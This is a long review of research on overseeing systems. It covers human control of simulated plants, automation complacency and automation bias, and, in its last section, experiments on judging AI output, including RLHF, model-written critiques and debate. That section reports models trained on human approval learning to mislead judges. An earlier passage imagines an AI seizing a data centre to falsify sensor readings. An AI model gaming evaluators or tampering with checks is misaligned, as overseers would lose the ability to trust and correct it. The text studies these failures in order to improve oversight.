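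The reader must also be able to recognise the trick, and extra readers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people each miss a fault 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. If they miss it because they are all watching the same misleading video, the figure is still 30 per cent. Adding a second camera at the side of the robot hand would be more useful than having more people watch the same video.

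A check can also lose its independence once the operator uses it as a target. The company with the call centre could phone a random sample of customers and ask whether their problems had been solved, which would soon reveal that staff were hanging up. But if it then based bonuses on the survey, staff would have a reason to plead for good ratings or steer unhappy customers away from it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, blames such distortions on the naive use of metrics, but says some forms are unavoidable. The company could keep the survey separate from pay, or use it for pay and find another check. It would also have to stop staff learning in advance which calls it would follow up.

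Finally, the system must not be able to alter the result of the check. ARC considers using many redundant sensors, and points out how hard it would be for a human rebellion today to succeed without leaving a trace. But if a sensor reading is just whatever ends up in a dataset, an AI that gained control of the data centre could change all the readings at once.

Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on full observation with many based on partial observation. This works when someone with enough time and access can judge a sampled case correctly. It is less useful for something like a community's well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure.

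## Experiments in which people steer systems they only partly understand

When people run a simulated system in a laboratory, the experimenter knows how it works and can compare how well they control it with how well they understand it. People often control the system fairly well while understanding little of it. When they succeed, they have no reason to look for mistakes in their understanding, and when they fail, they often blame the wrong thing.

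### Good control with little understanding

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run a computer-simulated sugar factory. Each month the player chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory made. The player tried to reach and hold a target output. Output, in thousands of tonnes, was twice the workforce in hundreds minus the previous month's output, with a random error of up to a thousand tonnes either way.

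Suppose the target is 9,000 tonnes and last month's output was 6,000. A player who hires 900 workers will get about 12,000 tonnes this month and about 6,000 the next with the same workforce. Someone who thinks only about the number of workers sees the same action produce very different results, as the pilots did with the autopilot's capture mode. In the factory, though, the value the player overlooks is last month's output, which they have just seen.

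Practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. In a review, Dienes and Berry (1997) describe the same pattern in later work, where people learn to reach and hold a target but cannot tell others how to make the decisions.

Many psychologists took this as evidence of unconscious learning. A more ordinary explanation is that players who reach the target early spend the rest of the session near it and rarely see what the factory does elsewhere, so they have less chance to learn the answers.

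People can also do well without understanding a system if they use a crude rule that doesn't require it. Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, asked ten students to act as fire chiefs in a simulated forest. A fire spreads while the fire-fighting units travel, so the chief has to send as many units as the fire will need when they arrive. The students sent an average of 4.2 units to distant fires that needed four, but they also sent 3.2 to nearby fires that needed one. They moved nearly all their units around the map before any fire had started, apparently so that they could treat every fire alike. In a second experiment, 40 other students could not move their units until a fire began. They performed worse and did not distinguish between nearby and distant fires.

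Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, gave 46 students simulated fires that needed either one unit or two. After each of 60 practice fires, the program told the student whether the decision was right, and if it was wrong, the student had to watch the correct solution. Decisions did not change significantly over the 60 fires. In a test without feedback, students who had practised mainly on the larger fires followed a rule that Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry". They sent two units to 49 per cent of the fires that needed one, but one unit to only 8 per cent of the fires that needed two.

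The rule works because an extra unit does little harm. The fire goes out, and the chief sees a success whether the estimate was accurate or far too high.

### Swings that the players caused

In other systems, an operator's excessive response later causes the operator a new problem. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) uses the beer distribution game, a board game that MIT developed for management students, to study this. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next player up the chain, and the factory brews it. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in stock and a dollar for every case owed that the player cannot deliver. After an order, beer takes at least three weeks to reach the factory's stock and at least four to reach any other player's stock.

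Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they start buying eight a week for the rest of the game. Only the retailer sees customers' orders. The players may not confer, but they can see one another's stocks on the board.

Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players and analysed the 11 games, with 44 players, whose records were accurate enough. Average costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information. Stocks ran out, and at worst players were on average 35 cases behind on deliveries. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and stocks peaked at about 40 cases. Customers' orders had risen by four cases a week, but the increase had grown to 28 by the time it reached the factory's orders.

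Most of the trouble came from players overlooking beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman fitted a decision rule to each player's orders and found that, on average, players took account of only 34 per cent of this beer. He compares ignoring it to ordering another dinner every time a waiter passes because one is still hungry. Suppose a factory is 30 cases short and each week orders two-thirds of the shortfall on top of its normal orders. By the time the first 20 extra cases arrive three weeks later, it has ordered 60 extra cases.

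After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw the pattern of customer demand. Most drew demand rising to a peak of 12 to 40 cases a week and then falling. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings, and some did not believe the real figures when they saw them. Many said they needed better demand forecasts. These would have helped somewhat, but a player who forgets outstanding orders can still order too much even with a perfect forecast.

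The players' mistake was partly reasonable. Three of the four never saw a customer's order, and the orders that reached the factory did swing. But each player could have compared the orders they received with the orders they placed. In one team, the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases a week to 20, and the factory responded by raising its own from 4 to 50. The factory player had both figures and could have seen from them that the factory was making the swing larger.

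Delays do not always cause this much difficulty. Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds: the time before a system begins to respond, the time the response takes, and the time before the operator hears about the result. All three look alike to someone waiting for news. According to Brehmer and Nählinder, earlier experiments with the fire simulation found that people soon learned to cope with the second kind, at least by sending many units quickly, but had considerable trouble with the other two. This may be because they could watch the units cross the map, but had to infer that a unit had not yet started or that a report was out of date.

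The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people larger systems to run, in which harm could take years to appear. Twelve participants governed a fictional region of East Africa. Most improved medical care and the food supply, and things went well until the population outgrew the harvests and there was famine. In another simulation, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. The more successful mayors asked more often why things happened and tested their hypotheses, while the less successful tended to treat their first guess as fact. This is a correlation, so it does not show that telling less successful mayors to test hypotheses would help.

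Dörner and Güss later watched individuals and teams work through simulations of a chocolate company, a semi-nomadic tribe in the Sahel and a series of wildfires, and compiled a taxonomy of the participants' errors.

### Judging a level from its flows

People misjudge how systems change even when there are no delays and nothing to control. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus, and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

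Nearly all participants could read the graph of people entering and leaving the store, as 96 per cent found the minute when most entered and 95 per cent the minute when most left. But only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest. The answer was minute 13, when the two lines crossed, because until then more people were entering than leaving. Another 29 per cent chose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Only 31 per cent found the minute when the store was emptiest, and a quarter thought the graph did not contain the answer.

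Cronin and colleagues attribute these errors to a belief that a level should follow the same pattern as the flows into it. An operator who believes this will relax too early when the flow into a reservoir starts to fall, because the water level and the risk of a flood keep rising as long as water enters faster than it leaves.

They also tried smaller numbers, different displays, more familiar settings and incentives, but many people still failed. They concluded that people struggle with the idea of accumulation itself. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* disputes this, reporting that most participants solved such problems when the problems were presented in words. If so, people may understand accumulation but fail to apply it when a graph of flows leads them to match shapes. That would be easier to correct, for example by plotting the level itself, but many operators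 do work from graphs.

### Experienced seaweed farmers

Most of these participants were students who spent an hour or two on an unfamiliar task, so the results may not apply well to people who have run a system for years. Sterman's players included senior executives of a computer company, but they too played a game for an afternoon. He did not find it credible that real managers forget their own orders, and thought it more likely that they do not know how much their competitors have on order.

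The best answer to the objection comes from seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, whose neglect of pod size came up earlier as a possible stable error. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) surveyed 489 of them. They had grown seaweed for an average of 18 years, and a crop takes only 35 to 40 days, so many must have harvested well over a hundred crops.

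To plant a crop, a farmer cuts raw seaweed from the last harvest into pieces, called pods, and ties them along lines in shallow water. Nearly all the farmers could say how far apart their lines were and how far apart the pods should be. But 86 per cent could not say how large their pods were, and 87 per cent would not guess at the best size. Pod sizes varied accordingly, and a typical farmer in one part of the study used sizes that differed by 39 grams, when the average pod weighed about 106 grams.

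Hanna and colleagues then ran trials on plots belonging to 117 of the farmers. For 65 of them, field workers sorted the farmer's own pods into small, medium and large, and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods of set weights across a wider range and also compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres. The farmers were present throughout and watched or helped as the field workers planted and weighed the pods and recorded the results.

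Hanna and colleagues estimated that the typical farmer in the first group could raise his income by 7 per cent by always using the best of the three sizes he already cut. For the second group, the estimate was 38 per cent. These figures assume that prices and other methods stay the same, and nobody measured later incomes. The farmers did keep track of spacing, and it was already about right. The best spacing was 15 centimetres for 80 per cent of them, and most farmers used it.

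The farmers cut pods of different sizes and could see how much each line produced, so every season was in effect an experiment. They did not learn from it because they did not record which sizes they had planted. By harvest, a pod's original size is no longer visible, whereas the distance between pods still is. The trials gave them more data of the same kind, and by the next survey their pod sizes had not changed significantly. They may have had less reason to watch closely because they knew they would get the results later.

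The field workers then gave each farmer a table of the returns from each size on his own plot, pointed out the best size and talked it through with him. About two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by 16 percentage points relative to farmers who had not taken part. Their pods were also about 7 grams larger than at the start, relative to the comparison group. This difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and not even at that level when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between farmers. The contrast with the survey taken before the summaries is more convincing. Chance alone would produce so large a difference about 0.3 per cent of the time, or 1.5 per cent in the stricter analysis.

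The average change in grams also understates the response, because some farmers learned that their pods were too large. The summary gave advice as well as information, so the farmers may simply have done what the visitors suggested, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole response. In the first survey, only about 10 per cent said they would change their methods because the government or a charity recommended it, while about 40 per cent said they would because of results from other plots.

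The farmers did well on spacing, which requires the same sort of arithmetic, and people can feel a difference of 39 grams by hand, so neither stupidity nor carelessness explains the error. Hanna and colleagues favour the same explanation as for other stable errors, that the farmers paid attention only to what they already believed was important. In their model, the loss from overlooking something can be far greater than the effort saved.

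Overlooking something important becomes more likely as a system grows more complicated. Suppose each of *N* inputs has a probability *p* of being important, and the operator has a probability *q* of expecting any given input to be important. The probability of overlooking at least one important input is then

1 − (*pq* + 1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 20 per cent of inputs are important and the operator expects 90 per cent to be important, the probability is 33 per cent with 20 inputs and 87 per cent with 100.

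### What helped people notice

More data did not help the farmers, and seeing the right answer immediately after every mistake did not help the students who fought 60 simulated fires. In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, verbal instruction helped people answer questions about the system but did not make them better at controlling it. Their control improved when they also talked through their decisions as they made them, though talking without the instruction had no effect.

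What people are shown may matter more than how soon they see it. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback Design for the Control of a Dynamic Multitasking System*, studied a simulation in which people had persistently performed worse than a machine-learning algorithm. They argue that the cause may have been the information people received rather than a limited capacity to handle several tasks. A literature review, *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, found that cognitive style generally made little difference to how well people performed or what they learned about the task, which suggests that choosing operators by cognitive style would achieve little.

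The best evidence from real work is for giving people summaries of relationships they have neglected. Hanna and colleagues cite an experiment in which free consulting raised productivity at Indian textile manufacturers by 17 per cent. Much of the advice covered things managers could have learned from their own plants, such as which designs had the most defects. They also cite a programme in which teachers watched videos of their own lessons while an expert pointed out how pupils reacted. The following year, their pupils' results improved enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th. In both cases the outsiders may have contributed new knowledge as well as directing attention, so the gains cannot be attributed only to pointing out what people had overlooked.

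Whoever writes the summary has to know which relationship to include. Hanna and colleagues suggest asking operators what they currently do before telling them anything. A manager who cannot say how often staff clean the factory floor is unlikely to have learned whether cleaning affects production. Asking would have identified pod size before anyone planted a trial line, but it would not have revealed the beer game players' problem, because they could say exactly what they had ordered.

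## Experiments in which people watch automation for failures

People made every decision themselves in the sugar factory and the beer game, but in an automated plant or cockpit a machine makes most of them, and much of the operator's job is to notice when the machine goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to this job. Experimenters have since measured how often people fail at it.

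### The job that automation leaves

Bainbridge wrote that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave people the tasks that nobody can think how to automate. In a control room, this usually means watching the automatic controls and taking over if they fail. She relied on Norman Mackworth's laboratory studies of vigilance, which she read as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then someone must notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

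She called such monitoring "humanly impossible", which is too strong for Mackworth's own results. His volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent of these in the first half hour and just over a quarter in each half hour after that, so their performance slipped and then levelled off. (A power station could hardly accept a miss rate of a quarter, of course.)

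Another of her arguments applies even to an operator who is paying full attention. A company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. That is a poor test if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough. Such an operator may catch a plainly absurd result, but will miss an execution gap that leaves the result looking ordinary.

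Bainbridge also expected operators' mental models of the process to decay. Manual operators might come in up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer lacks that feel, and has probably had little recent practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on skills that their staff had learned as manual operators and that the next generation would never learn. The most successful automatic systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would so rarely have to intervene.

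### Failures that busy people miss

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that steady automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the routine missed a malfunction, and the participant was supposed to notice and correct it.

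For some participants the automated routine was equally reliable throughout, catching either 14 of every 16 malfunctions or only 9. For others it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with variable automation caught about 82 per cent.

How well people monitored an automated routine seems to have depended on whether its reliability changed, rather than on how reliable it was. When reliability was constant, participants whose routine missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions did about as badly as those whose routine missed 2. A change in reliability may give people a reason to check again.

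When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people who monitored for conflicts between aircraft with a computer's help were also no worse at spotting the conflicts it missed than people who had no computer. So people in the flight simulation probably missed failures because their tasks competed for attention, not because of the tedium that Bainbridge emphasised.

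However, even the better routine missed a malfunction about every five minutes, so participants were not watching a display on which very little happens. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had the automation fail just once in a half-hour session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. This is closer to real operation, because a participant who has seen no failures cannot learn how often to expect them. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late, and people who had other tasks to do at the same time did worst.

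After noticing a failure, people still have to decide what to do about it. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system that made some or all of the decisions, and then made the system fail. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do next. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working through a problem to watching a machine work through it. The study mainly measured how fast people recovered from a failure, so it does not show how many would have noticed one.

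### Following the machine's advice

Automation can also mislead people by giving them false information. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared two groups of students in a simulated cockpit. One group had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and the other did not. The students knew that the instruments were always right.

When the aid failed to signal an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Psychologists call both errors automation bias.

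The aid may still be worth having. If people responded to every event it reported and to 59 per cent of the rest, they would miss fewer events than unaided people as long as the aid reported more than about 93 per cent of all events. But almost all the protection would then come from the aid. A company that counts on the person as a second, independent check would overestimate its safety, because people check less when they have the aid.

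Despite their professional experience, airline pilots acted on a false warning of an engine fire in a 1998 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues. The other instruments showed a healthy engine, but the pilots shut it down, and many later remembered further signs of fire that had never appeared.

### What pilots saw on the mode display

An operator can miss a departure from intended behaviour because they did not look at the right instrument, or because they looked and did not understand what it showed. In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens separated these possibilities by tracking pilots' eyes and testing their knowledge of the autopilot afterwards.

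In an experiment described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter played the other pilot. Air traffic control changed the runway, the altitude limits and the route, so that the pilots repeatedly had to reset the autopilot. At three points the experimenters changed the mode display artificially to see whether the pilot would notice.

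One event concerned the start of the descent. The autopilot follows the planned path down in a mode called VNAV PTH, but in VNAV ALT the aircraft does not begin to descend when it should. The two modes look the same in level flight except for a few letters on the mode display. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that as the simulated aircraft approached the point of descent in VNAV ALT, only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the right mode before it got there. Of the other 16, 9 looked at the wrong mode shown on the display and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

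In the problem with the autopilot's capture mode, the value that decided the outcome appeared nowhere in the cockpit. Here the display was accurate, and more than half of the pilots who went wrong had looked at it. They may have read "VNAV" without registering the letters after it, or read all of it without knowing what the mode would do. Eye tracking cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so the experimenters also tested what the pilots knew. Across the study, both gaps in pilots' understanding and displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see contributed to the failures.

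Pilots paid far more attention to basic readings, such as speed and altitude, than to the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had taken effect, or to notice when the autopilot changed mode by itself. Relying on the basic readings is reasonable for most of a flight, since a wrong mode usually affects speed or altitude eventually. But in VNAV ALT these readings were normal until the aircraft should have begun to descend, so a pilot who relied on them would notice the problem late.

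A second pilot may not notice a fault that the first one misses. In an experiment with two-person crews, the flying pilot spent an average of 213 seconds looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, when flying by hand, and 48 seconds with the autopilot on. The monitoring pilot's time also fell, from 59 seconds to 40. Both spent more time on the navigation display. If both pay less attention to the same instrument, they are likely to miss the same fault.

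Eye-tracking can underestimate or overestimate what pilots notice. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots pick up some changes through peripheral vision, so they may have noticed a change on an instrument they never looked at directly. A pilot looking at a display may also be listening to the radio or thinking about a holiday. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which viewers followed particular actions in a video and almost half failed to see someone in a gorilla costume walk through the scene.

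### Rare targets

People can miss a rare item even when it is in front of them and their only task is to find it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

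People miss more partly because they learn to stop searching sooner when "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer. They also need stronger evidence before they report finding something. Some of the extra misses therefore follow from sound reasoning about base rates, since a suspicious shadow is much less likely to be a tool when few bags contain one.

Other misses are slips. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people take back their last answer, and the tendency to miss rare targets nearly disappeared, which suggests that many had pressed "no" too quickly and realised it at once. Later experiments by Wolfe's group used harder pictures, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

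Radiologists, like volunteers searching unfamiliar pictures, miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where very few images show cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. An operator who passes a test with many planted faults may therefore do much worse at work, where faults are rare.

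### Whether complacency is a fault

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure cannot prove "complacency", a word that suggests the operator was lazy or too trusting, because even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

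Misses can be unavoidable when an operator has too many gauges to check each one often enough. If a fault shows on a gauge for two minutes, an operator who glances at the gauge every ten minutes will miss four-fifths of such faults. Glancing every two minutes would catch them all. At five seconds a glance, this would take two and a half minutes an hour for one gauge and 75 minutes an hour for 30 gauges.

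This defence works less well for the people in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues whose automation missed 7 malfunctions in every 16. They would have found something wrong every minute or two if they had looked. People who had the same three tasks but whose automation varied in reliability caught more than twice as many failures, so closer monitoring was evidently possible. It may still have worsened steering or fuel management, and it is hard to call the first group's choice a mistake without knowing how much they cared about each task.

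J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey addressed the objection more directly in 2008. They had 24 people supervise a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and they knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants checked too few of these readings. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, most people did not follow it, and those who did had tended to check the least.

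Psychologists also disagree about why attention declines over a long watch. Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people withdraw their effort and continue mindlessly. If so, they should find vigilance tasks easy. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested this by measuring how demanding and stressful people found two kinds of vigilance task. It concluded instead that sustained attention is hard work and that people have a limited capacity for it.

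It matters which explanation is right, because a more demanding task might help a mindless watcher but would not help a tired one. In one simulation, people monitored a partly automated car for hazards during a 40-minute drive. They detected fewer hazards as time passed, reported high workload and stress, and did worse when the experimenters made the monitoring more demanding. These results favour Grier and colleagues' explanation. Inattention is partly under people's control, though. Mumaw and Billman cite a finding by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler that pilots' minds wander while they monitor, but that pilots may suppress this when they expect a short, important period.

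### How much to automate

A designer can have a computer collect readings, analyse them, recommend an action or carry it out, and can leave a person more or less control at each stage of the task. Researchers call the combination of these choices the degree of automation.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that had varied the degree of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) had reported a similar pattern in an experiment with a single task. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only in normal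 conditions, and handing over that work made it harder for them to recover from a failure.

Whether a higher degree of automation is worthwhile depends on how often failures occur and how serious they are. If it saves a minute on each normal run and adds 20 minutes to the recovery from each failure, it saves time overall unless more than 1 run in 21 fails. But if slow recovery can destroy the plant, the risk could outweigh the time saved even at a much lower failure rate. Operators see the time saved every day but the slower recovery only when something fails, so experience with a reliable system will make the higher degree of automation look better than it is.

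Most of these experiments used simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning instead tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that this had not been a proper test of the effect. The dispute doesn't change the average result for simplified tasks, but it gives designers reason to be cautious about applying that result to a crew who know their plant well and have procedures to follow.

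### Remedies that experimenters have tried

Taking over an automated task for a short time can help people detect its later failures. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants took over the automated monitoring for a short period in the middle of the experiment and then returned it to the computer. Some did so at a set time and others only if they had been performing poorly. Both schedules improved their detection of later failures. Bainbridge had made a similar suggestion for plants, that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible.

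Moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen does less to help people notice failures. Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tried this in 1997, placing the gauges close to the steering task, and people still missed failures. This fits the finding that pilots can look directly at the displayed mode without acting on it.

In these experiments, training and accountability reduced some errors, but adding a second person did not. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000 that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no more likely to notice what the aid had failed to report. Pairs of people made both kinds of error as often as individuals did. In another of their experiments, published the same year, people who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In the experiment by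 Bahner and colleagues, people who experienced failures during training checked more readings before accepting a diagnosis, though some still checked too few.

The most direct way to reduce misses of rare targets is to make the targets more common. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of pictures with many targets, with feedback on every answer, reduced misses when targets became rare again. People also raised more false alarms, as would be expected if they had become more willing to say yes. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often for this purpose would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting faults in a simulator avoids that problem, but operators then know they are in a simulation.

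She preferred to have machines do more of the watching and to build automatic systems that "fail obviously". Since a controller can hide a fault by correcting for it, she wanted the automation to monitor its own unusual corrections as well. If an operator has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient and loses some of the advantage that led the company to install it.

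Training people where to look is difficult. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reviewed the research and official guidance for the US Federal Aviation Administration and held focus groups with twelve aviation professionals. She found wide agreement that pilots should monitor better, but large gaps in knowledge of what good scanning involves. The guidance mostly described the desired result, not how to achieve it. Airlines have begun to consider using eye-trackers in training. Mumaw and Billman suggest also testing what the pilot has understood, such as by briefly covering a display and asking what it showed, or by setting up a flight in which a pilot who understands the mode will change it.

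## Experiments in which people and tools check AI systems

People who judge an AI system's work can miss its errors for the same reasons that pilots miss an autopilot's. Developers also often use people's judgements to train the system, which creates a problem that pilots do not have. Researchers have tested how well people judge AI work, with and without help, and whether people or automated tools can find a fault deliberately hidden in a model.

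### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. They hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and were not told whether an output came from before or after the training.

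The training rewarded outputs that people would probably approve. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two versions of a reward model trained on people's ratings. For the programming task, they first observed that people checking code typically ran two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
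|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more often correct after training than before. Developers who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress.

The judges took at least as much care over programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect reward rather than training in general. Lang and Forré cite the experiment as a case of the mistaken beliefs they describe in their theory of evaluators.

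These results come from people working under time pressure. They had three minutes, which is too short to read a whole passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters each, and far weaker than current ones. Stronger models make fewer errors on tasks like these, but the remaining errors may be harder for people to spot.

Wen and colleagues also warn that spot checks may not reveal the problem, since a developer who reads a sample of outputs can be misled as the judges were. Spot checks worked in the earlier example of the language model with three possible answers because the reader could recognise a trick answer on sight.

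### Model-written critiques

One response is to give the judge a second AI that looks for errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code so that they knew what a good review should mention.

Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries and some of the bugs were difficult.

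The models also reported many more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but included more false ones. Engineers face the same trade-off when setting an alarm threshold, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

People who started from CriticGPT's review, and could delete or add comments, wrote much more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer false alarms, so the people helped mostly by removing these.

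McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer and the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases found the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much only 6 per cent of the time.

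The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24 per cent applies only to answers that CriticGPT had criticised. The 24 per cent does show that the first reviewers had missed hundreds of errors. But about three-quarters of CriticGPT's reports led to no substantial change, so a reviewer would spend much of the time on minor or imaginary problems. Some of the lower ratings may have been mistakes, since a wrong criticism can persuade people just as a wrong answer can.

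### Debate

A critic helps only if the judge can tell a good criticism from a bad one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development that most people know little about, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft. They then read an exchange in which two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and chose again.

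In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a change that chance would produce about 3 per cent of the time. In a comparison group, one AI adviser argued for a single statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

The judges' accuracy rose by 16 points, a large gain, but they ended up only about 8 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They started below 50 per cent partly because the experimenters chose statements that fitted common false beliefs and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. Debate therefore did more to correct misconceptions than to make the judges reliable. The two groups' final scores differed by only 9 points, which could easily happen by chance with about 90 people in one group and 80 in the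 other.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among people who had read a debate in this experiment or a related one, 61 per cent chose correctly. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 per cent did, but they made little more than a quarter of the judgements. An operator could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, if enough experts were available, but one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

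Combining several people's answers also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the answers and counted votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve their answers further.

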